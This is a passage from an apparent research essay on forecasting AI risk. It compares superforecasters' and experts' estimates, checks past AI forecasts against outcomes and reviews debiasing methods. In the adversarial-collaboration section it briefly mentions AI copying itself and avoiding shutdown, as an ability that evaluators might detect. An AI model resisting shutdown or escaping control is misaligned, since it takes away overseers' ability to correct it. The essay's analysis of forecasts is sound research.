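LEAP's catastrophe forecasts allow a similar check on a single group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The figure for AI was 10%, which leaves about 5 points for everything else. Under slow progress, the AI figure was 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5 points. If thinking about rapid AI progress had led experts to give less weight to nuclear war and pandemics, the remainder should have been smaller in the rapid scenario. These calculations are rough because they combine medians.

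### Assuming that AGI arrives

After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, so disagreement over whether AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap.

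Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast when they assume AGI. But the original question asked about extinction caused by AI, while the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had already given extinction from any cause a median probability of 1%. Anyone who read the later question literally might have raised their estimate of that risk only slightly or not at all.

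### Long-range forecasts and the views of others

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk.

Karger and colleagues attribute the first finding to a lack of feedback on long-range forecasts. Someone who forecasts next year's events will soon find out if they were wrong, which encourages caution. People won't have to answer for a forecast about 2100, so they are freer to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Focalism could produce the same pattern if the obstacles to an event next year are obvious (a law already passed, a project already late) and those to an event in 2090 are not.

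But an unbiased person might also forecast this way. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it outperforms people in most fields should expect little harm in the next two years and a great deal later. Their forecasts would then follow from their theory of the danger, which may or may not be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so short-range accuracy doesn't favour either group so far.

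The overestimate of other people's views looks more like focalism. A person who has an AI catastrophe constantly in mind may assume that others do too. Differences between the two groups may also have a more ordinary explanation. Hadshar reports that both groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, and that superforecasters did better overall because they predicted one another more accurately. This may be because superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

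### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had referred them. Many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

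Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and talking to the other side, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (including the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well.

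The sceptics' result tells us most about focalism. In the laboratory, students who briefly imagined an election result came to think it more likely. These superforecasters spent about two working weeks considering AI catastrophes with people who found them plausible, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. Attention evidently doesn't always inflate an estimate, at least when people also think about the objections. The concerned group's fall of five percentage points is in the direction that focalism predicts for people who are reminded of obstacles, but 11 people are too few to tell a small effect from chance.

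The Institute also asked participants to find "cruxes", the events by 2030 that would most change each side's estimate. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments but said such a finding would change their estimate, while the concerned group would be reassured if several more years passed without one. But the Institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, so disputes about the near future account for little of the disagreement. Many popular topics, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years, weren't strong cruxes.

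The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI would come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed about what would follow. When the Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The sceptics also expected society to respond better to the dangers, and thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

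The concerned participants could summarise the sceptics' arguments, so they knew about these countervailing factors but gave them less weight. The simplest form of focalism therefore doesn't describe this disagreement. A subtler form might, if years spent on one scenario make its obstacles seem weaker.

Over a thousand years, the groups' estimates were much closer. The Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause at least one of three bad outcomes: extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The longer period alone can't explain the sceptics' jump from 0.12%, because that risk, repeated every 77 years, would reach only about 1.6% in a thousand. The rest must come from the wider range of outcomes, danger that the sceptics expect after 2100, or the effect of seeing several bad outcomes listed together. The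 effect of the list can't be measured because the Institute didn't ask a second group about the outcomes without it.

The Institute found differences in worldview behind these disputes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the record of more intelligent species, above all humans, driving others extinct. It adds that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

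A sceptic would say those many steps invite the conjunction fallacy. But a reader commenting on the Institute's post pointed out that the concerned group's own summary began by claiming that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". On that view, survival depends on a long chain of steps, and people who think it likely are making the error. The commenter added that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this point out. Which outcome requires the long chain depends on how AI systems behave by default, so we can't settle it with psychology alone.

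### Who becomes an expert

Some of the gap must come from recruitment. The Institute looked for experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When a reader of the biorisk results asked about this, Williams and the Institute replied that their specialists were probably more worried than, say, people at a global health security conference. Someone who thinks AI has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so a panel of people who have made that their career will give high estimates even if none of them has made an error.

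LEAP's experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI specialists. The rough calculation from LEAP's scenario forecasts put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 3.7% and 8.0%. The median forecast among the XPT's AI specialists was 12%, using the same definition of catastrophe, despite their having seen four fewer years of AI progress. This fits the idea that the XPT recruited unusually worried experts.

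Recruitment doesn't explain everything. The AI researchers in ESPAI hadn't signed up to study extinction, yet their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, higher than the 3% that the XPT's specialists gave for extinction by 2100. The ESPAI question was broader, and respondents answered it as part of a longer survey, whereas XPT participants worked on theirs for months. Still, high estimates are common well beyond people who work on existential risk.

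### Knowledge and base rates

AI specialists may also know more than superforecasters. In the XPT, some participants argued that estimates should be higher because AI had been advancing faster than most experts predicted. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on questions about politics and economics that ran for two years or less. Assuming that things will stay as they are usually works well on such questions, but it may lead superforecasters astray about a technology with no precedent.

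The teams' discussions of nuclear war show how little a base rate can constrain a forecast. No nuclear catastrophe, as the Institute defines it, has happened, so most forecasters took the base rate to be zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years. One team remarked that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some used the rule of three, which says that if an event hasn't happened in n years, its annual probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 77 years, that upper bound is 3.9% a year, or about a 95% chance by 2100. Seventy-seven years without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with almost any forecast for the rest of the century, and a forecaster who gives a 4% chance by 2100 has relied mainly on judgment.

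Superforecasters don't always follow base rates, either. Several teams used historical data to calculate a 20–24% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63% and the biology specialists' was 8.14%. Both groups thought modern medicine had made the past a poor guide, and the superforecasters departed further from the historical rate. They accepted that the world had changed in a way that made it safer. It is harder to tell whether they were too reluctant to accept changes that might make it more dangerous, because no comparable history exists for AI.

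Other forecasters who care about accuracy have given higher figures than the superforecasters. Hadshar lists a 1.9% estimate from Metaculus users for an AI failure that kills more than 95% of humanity by 2100. That is five times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction, though the outcome is somewhat broader. The superforecasters' low figure and the experts' high one may each partly reflect the habits of one community.

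Disagreement shrinks when forecasters have direct evidence. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Participants in the XPT also saw one another's forecasts, but they had no trial to settle whether AI could cause extinction.

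### The comparison in 2026

In the spring of 2026, superforecasters on LEAP's panel no longer gave lower estimates than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

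The two groups also gave similar dates for advanced AI. In LEAP's previous wave, the Institute asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050.

Superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability and a slightly earlier date than the experts, the opposite of what we would expect if experts inflated their estimates simply because they concentrate on AI. The public thinks about AI less than either group, so its 35% somewhat supports the idea that attention raises estimates. But the public also gave the highest figures for nuclear war in the XPT, although few people spend much time thinking about nuclear war. Lack of knowledge explains both results at least as well.

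The 2026 questions differ from those that divided the groups in 2022. A disaster that kills 50 people resembles accidents and cyberattacks that have already happened, so superforecasters can apply their usual methods to it. Respondents most often expected such a disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack. The Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so superforecasters may still consider it much less likely than experts do. The results of both the XPT and LEAP are consistent with experts exaggerating only remote and extreme outcomes. They are also consistent with superforecasters underestimating outcomes that have no precedent.

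Agreement between the groups doesn't show that either is right. LEAP asked both about the same AI disaster, described on its own, so comparing their answers would not reveal any inflation that the wording caused in both groups.

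## How past AI forecasts compare with what happened

Only outcomes can show whether experts or superforecasters are right, but in 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked resolved forecasts. They divide forecasts into three stages: what AI can do, whether people deploy it, and how society changes as a result.

If forecasters overestimate AI's impacts because they neglect countervailing factors, their error should grow at each stage from capability to use to effect. Suppose software needs one technical breakthrough to read X-rays as well as a doctor. Hospitals will use it only if regulators also approve it, insurers pay for it and doctors accept it. It will reduce the cost of health care only if hospitals also reorganise their work and pass on the savings. If each of these conditions has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probabilities are 80% for the capability,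 41% for its use and 26% for the lower cost. Someone who thinks only about the breakthrough would say 80% each time, which is right for the capability but about three times too high for the lower cost.

### Benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad

The XPT asked for forecasts of AI's best scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It also asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In its 2025 review of the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability that each group had given to what happened:

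| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on every question. The experts' greater attention to AI evidently didn't make their forecasts on these questions too high.

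Other contests gave similar results. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict progress on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that they underestimated it, as did forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts' forecasts were even lower, whereas in the XPT they were higher than superforecasters'. Knowing more about AI therefore doesn't reliably make benchmark forecasts more accurate.

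LEAP's experts made the same kind of error more recently. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump in score looks larger than the actual improvement.

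Benchmark scores may rise faster than useful ability for other reasons. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that test questions have leaked into models' training data. A forecaster could therefore judge AI's usefulness well and still predict too low a score.

### Counting the events that didn't happen

An average forecast of 9.7% for events that occurred is, on its own, weak evidence about calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of 40 events and four of them happen, that person is perfectly calibrated, even though they gave the four events that happened an average probability of only 10%. Anyone who looked only at those four would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated change, because they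 would miss the 36 events that didn't happen.

The XPT's four AI questions partly avoid this problem because they were about scores and a date, which can surprise forecasters in either direction. If the percentages in the table are the chances each group gave to a result at least that good, a calibrated group's percentages should average about 50% over many questions. On four unrelated questions, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less by luck about 1 time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about 1 time in 25.

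But the same advances in language models raised the results on all four questions, so they may amount to little more than one surprise. The Institute's average also leaves out the tournament's other indicators of AI progress.

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did worse than both a rule that assumes no change and a rule that extends the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps errors that everyone shares, so most of the individuals' disadvantage looks like random error instead of a shared tendency to exaggerate change.

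### ESPAI's milestones

Katja Grace and her colleagues reported the first ESPAI results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They noted that respondents expected many milestones within a decade, and wrote that these would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for the 18 tasks that all three rounds of their survey included. Respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the tasks. They also gave later dates for automating truck driving, surgery and retail sales, but an earlier date for automating AI research. Later forecasts aren't outcomes, but they are some evidence that researchers in 2016 expected particular capabilities too soon.

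Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the average forecast date for 32 tasks moved one year earlier, and by 2023 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Two of the tasks they expected by 2028 were building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for some purpose). Both are feasible now, since AI models complete most software tasks that take a person several hours. This is consistent with the forecasts, because an event with a 50% chance of happening by 2028 will often happen by 2026.

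Milestones that respondents expected too soon will be harder to identify. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if no laboratory wants to. If no robot has outrun the fastest people over five kilometres by the forecast date, the task could be too hard, or nobody may have tried. When a system does perform a task, we know that the task is feasible and became so some time earlier. A list of milestones met will therefore make ESPAI's respondents look too cautious unless someone also judges whether the unmet ones are feasible.

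### The Millennium Prize problems

The clearest miss concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them before AI solved any. Three groups forecast when AI would solve another, under different conditions:

| Forecasters | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | AI solves a long-standing problem, such as one of these, without more human input | Later than HLMI, for which the date was 2047 |
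| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts the question between August and September 2025. The 60% figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the 20% figure from a news summary by Victoria Bazir. If the chance were the same every year, 20% by the end of 2030 would be about 4% a year. Only 17 people contributed to the Metaculus forecast, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

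On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

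On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it the next day.

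The Riemann proof clearly meets LEAP's condition but not ESPAI's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes proof comes much closer to ESPAI's condition. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and directed the agents, which built on methods developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. But any human solver would also have used published work, and the agents worked autonomously once they started. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, ESPAI's aggregate forecast was more than 20 years too late.

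Forecasters had been right until shortly before. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), 87 people saw almost no chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, so a single solution wouldn't prove that LEAP's experts were badly calibrated. But the forecasts stayed low in 2026. According to Kai Williams, superforecasters in LEAP's thirteenth wave gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the Riemann hypothesis was then solved.

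These questions each described a single scenario, yet the answers were not too high, possibly because solving any of the six open Millennium problems would have counted. People tend to underestimate the chance of at least one success among several possibilities. If each problem had an independent 10% chance of being solved by some date, the chance of at least one solution would be 47%. A respondent who thought only of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the six, would have missed most of that chance. Someone who knew the research on fluid equations would have been better placed to answer. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a breakdown in a simpler set of equations, using an external force that was too irregular for the prize's rules. The main remaining step was to find a similar construction with a smooth force.

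Thinking about obstacles can also make a forecast worse. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao explained that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Tao had thought carefully about the main difficulty, but the AI-assisted proof came much sooner than he suggested.

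### Effects on the economy and society

Far fewer forecasts of AI's effects have resolved. The XPT's 38 resolved questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and indicators of AI progress, but not AI's effects on jobs or growth. Its questions on labour force participation and on the share of American GDP from software and information services resolve in 2030. LEAP has asked more questions about AI's effects, but most of its forecasts are also for 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers.

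| Measure | Level before the forecast | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of American electricity use | About 1% | 7% |
| Share of American work hours in which people use AI | About 4% | 18% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | About 6% | 15% |
| Worldwide capacity of the largest data centres | 36 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts |
| Share of new hires at 15 technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | About 7% |

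LEAP also asked about hiring and data-centre capacity in 2026, so a first check will be possible once companies and energy agencies publish full-year figures. Its forecasts of cybercrime losses run to 2031, and most of those for AI-caused disasters run to 2050.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, provides the best available measurement of an economic effect of AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

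The data-centre figure is small partly because companies spend most of the money on imports, which don't count towards American GDP. If a boom raised investment by 1% of GDP and three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, output would rise directly by only 0.25%. Anyone who predicted the effect from the size of the investment alone would have ignored imports.

But the economists' forecasts in the study by Karger and colleagues don't show that mistake. The median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was close to the recent rate, and only modestly higher assuming rapid AI progress. Furman's estimate doesn't contradict these forecasts, but it isn't much of a test of them, because it covers data-centre construction and the rise in share prices, not growth over five years. The rapid scenario also describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of its effects would come after 2026.

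The superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* takes obstacles to adoption into account, comparing AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless vehicles to take over almost completely in the end, but thought a forecast of 7% by 2027 was too high because companies have to deal with regulation city by city.

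Some public predictions about AI's effects were much too high. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but by the end of 2020 it had none. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later. However, people remember these predictions because they failed, so they are as selective a sample as a list of only the milestones AI has met. Musk also had a commercial reason for optimism, and neither man was answering a survey.

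Some resolved XPT forecasts were too optimistic about cost and deployment, but for climate technology rather than AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

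The specialists expected more change than superforecasters in both cases, as they did on the AI benchmarks. The specialists' optimism made their forecasts more accurate for AI scores but less accurate for climate technology. Whether it improves forecasts of AI's effects may depend on whether those effects behave more like benchmark scores or carbon capture.

### Does the pattern fit neglect of countervailing factors?

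Forecasts of AI's capabilities have mostly been too low, while several forecasts of how fast people would deploy a technology have been too high. Raising a benchmark score mainly takes a better model, while a plant that captures carbon dioxide needs funding, permits, cheap energy and someone to pay for the result.

Neglect of countervailing factors can't explain why the capability forecasts were too low. If thinking about a scenario raises its estimate, something else must have lowered those forecasts by more. Forecasters may have assumed that progress would stay as slow as it had been, or may not have realised how much companies would spend on training. The wording of a benchmark question could, for example, have raised an estimate from 5% to 9% and still left it far too low. Without a comparison group that answered a differently worded question, the results show only the combined error,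 not how much the wording contributed.

The comparison also mixes different groups of forecasters, technologies and time spans. Climate forecasters may have trusted government targets too much, and the economic effects of AI may take longer to appear than most of these forecasts allow. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI follows a similar path, low growth in 2026 would be weak evidence that forecasts for 2050 are too high.

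Two errors could cancel each other out. Suppose an economist expects AI to complete 20% of office tasks by 2027 and therefore to raise output by 1%. AI turns out to complete 40%, which by the economist's reasoning should raise output by about 2%, but output rises by only 1%. The output forecast was right only because the economist underestimated the technology and overestimated its effect on the economy. Conditional forecasts would reveal the second error, because analysts could check the forecast made for the level of AI progress that actually occurred.

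A better test would score the same people's forecasts of AI's capabilities and effects over the same period. LEAP's 2030 questions come close to this. If experts' forecasts of coding scores prove too low and their 18% forecast for work hours proves too high, a plausible explanation would be that they neglected the obstacles to adoption. If both prove too low, it would be much harder to argue that these questions had inflated estimates of AI's effects.

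None of the resolved forecasts tests estimates of extinction, and those due in 2030 will barely test them. Hadshar reports XPT estimates of extinction by 2030 so low that humanity's survival until then would favour the superforecasters over the AI specialists by a factor of only 1.0002. An XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists is more informative. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. It would support their view of how soon AGI arrives, but not of whether it would kill everyone.

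## Methods for widening attention and how well they work

Psychologists have tested several ways of prompting people to consider more than one outcome before they answer. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decisions, identifying biases doesn't reliably help people on its own, and researchers should judge a remedy by whether it improves calibration. By that standard, a prompt that lowers estimates of an AI scenario doesn't necessarily correct inflation.

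### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several errors of judgment come from the same failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on weighing new evidence about a social issue and the other on testing an impression of someone's personality. They got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible did. Only asking experts in an AI survey to be objective may therefore do little to reduce bias, and asking them to write down why the scenario might not happen should work better.

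Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts, too, were less influenced by a suggested value if they listed arguments against it. Bouchard feared that LEAP's slow scenario would act as such an anchor. The remedy would be to ask panellists why even that scenario might be too ambitious.

The number of reasons matters, however. In one experiment on how people cling to beliefs, participants who had to list many reasons for an alternative outcome became more attached to the original outcome than participants who listed only a few. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding reasons as a sign that the alternative was unlikely. Asking for two or three obstacles to an AI scenario is probably safer than asking for ten.

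The instruction to consider "the opposite" is also ambiguous in an AI survey. An expert who gives extinction a 5% chance already expects humanity to survive, so one who followed the instruction literally would look for ways extinction could happen and might raise the estimate. But the opposite of the scenario in the question is survival, and thinking harder about that should lower the estimate. Organisers who want to counteract focalism have to say which they mean, and their choice pushes the answers in one direction.

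### Explaining more than one outcome

Hirt and Markman tested whether the second outcome has to be the opposite of the first. They gave 307 students case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter that showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. Some explained two of these. All then rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

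| What students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Negative relationship only | 5.9 |
| No relationship only | 8.1 |
| Positive relationship only | 10.1 |
| Any two of the three | 8.2 to 8.9 |
| Nothing | 8.2 |

Explaining a second possibility removed the bias, whichever possibility it was. Students who explained a positive relationship and no relationship didn't give higher ratings than those who explained a negative relationship and no relationship, as they would have if they had been averaging the two possibilities. In their written reasons, students who had explained two possibilities also mentioned more relationships than those who had explained one, including relationships they hadn't explained.

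In another experiment, 548 students read about two school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Those who explained a convincing Norwood win favoured Norwood in their predictions. Those who explained both a convincing and a narrow Norwood win did not, although they remembered facts more favourable to Norwood than students who had explained nothing did. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second outcome makes people realise that the result is open and then consider further possibilities themselves. Their third experiment showed that the method depends on the alternative being plausible.

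Forecasting panels that ask for written reasons could adopt this method with little extra work. Someone who has explained how AI might do most office work by 2035 could also explain how it might do only a third. The method may do much less for an ordinary survey that doesn't ask for reasons, because the second explanation only brought students back to the ratings of those who had explained nothing. Those ratings were still higher than the evidence justified, presumably because students already believed that firefighters need to take risks. A researcher who has spent years imagining advanced AI might also keep the beliefs they brought to the survey.

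The way people give their answers probably matters too. Hirt and Markman's students gave a single rating, so moving towards one relationship meant moving away from its opposite. Tetlock's political experts rated each scenario separately, and considering more scenarios pushed their total probabilities past 100%.

### Listing what is unknown

In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argue that people are overconfident partly because they ignore missing information, not only because they favour one answer. In one experiment, 254 participants answered eight trivia questions with four options each and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Roughly a third of them first wrote down two facts they didn't know that would have helped. Another group wrote two reasons why one of the options they had rejected might be correct.

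| Prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for another option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two prompts reduced overconfidence by similar amounts. Listing missing facts made people less sure of their answers, while arguing for another option left their confidence unchanged but helped them choose better. In an earlier experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, arguing the other side had the same effect, raising the share of correct answers from 62.9% to 69.7%.

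A prompt that made everyone less confident would make well-calibrated people underconfident. Walters and colleagues checked for this with 250 adults and a random selection of questions. On topics where people were usually overconfident, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On other topics it had no reliable effect. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063), so the evidence that the prompt lowers confidence only where people are overconfident is only suggestive.

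Trivia questions have known answers, and a person who doesn't know which car has the larger engine can easily name the missing information. Walters and colleagues point out that the prompt can't make people think of a fact if they never learned that it matters. A non-expert judging whether a country has nuclear weapons won't list "whether it has enriched uranium" without knowing that such weapons need it. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher forecasting AI's effect on hospitals may not know that insurers' payment rules matter, and would need to hear it from someone else.

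For unlikely AI scenarios, the prompt might even raise estimates. Walters and colleagues predict that awareness of unknowns moves probabilities towards 1/n, where n is the number of options, so towards 50% for a yes-or-no question about extinction. Under this theory, an expert who first says 5% might say 8% after listing unknowns about future AI systems. If focalism had already inflated the 5%, the prompt would have added to the error.

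The method suits questions about quantities better, since a person who is aware of unknowns should give a wider range without moving its centre. Walters and colleagues suggest this use but didn't test it. Asking for the two ends of a range separately is a simpler change that also helps. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that Soll and Klayman found people more overconfident when they gave one 80% range than when they estimated its lower and upper ends separately. Surveys could ask separately for the year by which full automation is 10% likely and the year by which it is 90% likely.

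### Starting from similar past cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo recommended in 1993 that forecasters begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases with known results. Kahneman had once worked with a team writing a school curriculum. The members estimated they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, because he hadn't applied what he knew about other teams to his own. The project took eight years.

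Someone forecasting AI's impacts would first ask how often similar technologies had done what the scenario describes, then consider what is special about AI. This uses knowledge the expert already has, and it doesn't depend on thinking of each obstacle, because past cases include the effects of obstacles that nobody foresaw.

Evidence on technology costs favours using past data. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for energy technologies with forecasts from models based on historical cost trends in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The models' central estimates were closer to the costs observed in 2019, and their ranges contained the observed costs more often. Historical averages are also difficult to outperform in other fields. UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in which social scientists forecast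 social trends for a year and did no better, on average, than simple statistical methods or the general public.

For a new technology, experts can help choose the reference class. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. The analyst then looks up how quickly costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues tried this on solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. AI experts could rate how much retraining a product requires or how closely regulators watch it, and analysts could then estimate the speed of adoption from historical data.

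This method is hard to apply to AI because forecasters can defend very different reference classes. Suppose someone wants to know whether AI will do most of the translation work in Europe by 2032. If the class is earlier office machines, and 3 of 20 took over most of their task within ten years, the starting point is 15%. If the class is software that costs almost nothing to install, and 9 of 15 such products did so, it is 60%. The argument then shifts from the forecast to the choice of class. For an AI catastrophe there may be no useful class, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought of slow historical change and the concerned participants thought of species that drove others extinct.

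Starting from past data can also produce estimates that are too low. Meng and colleagues found that all the methods, including the models, underestimated progress in almost every technology. Forecasters who began with AI's past rate of progress on mathematics benchmarks also underestimated progress.

### Full sets of answers

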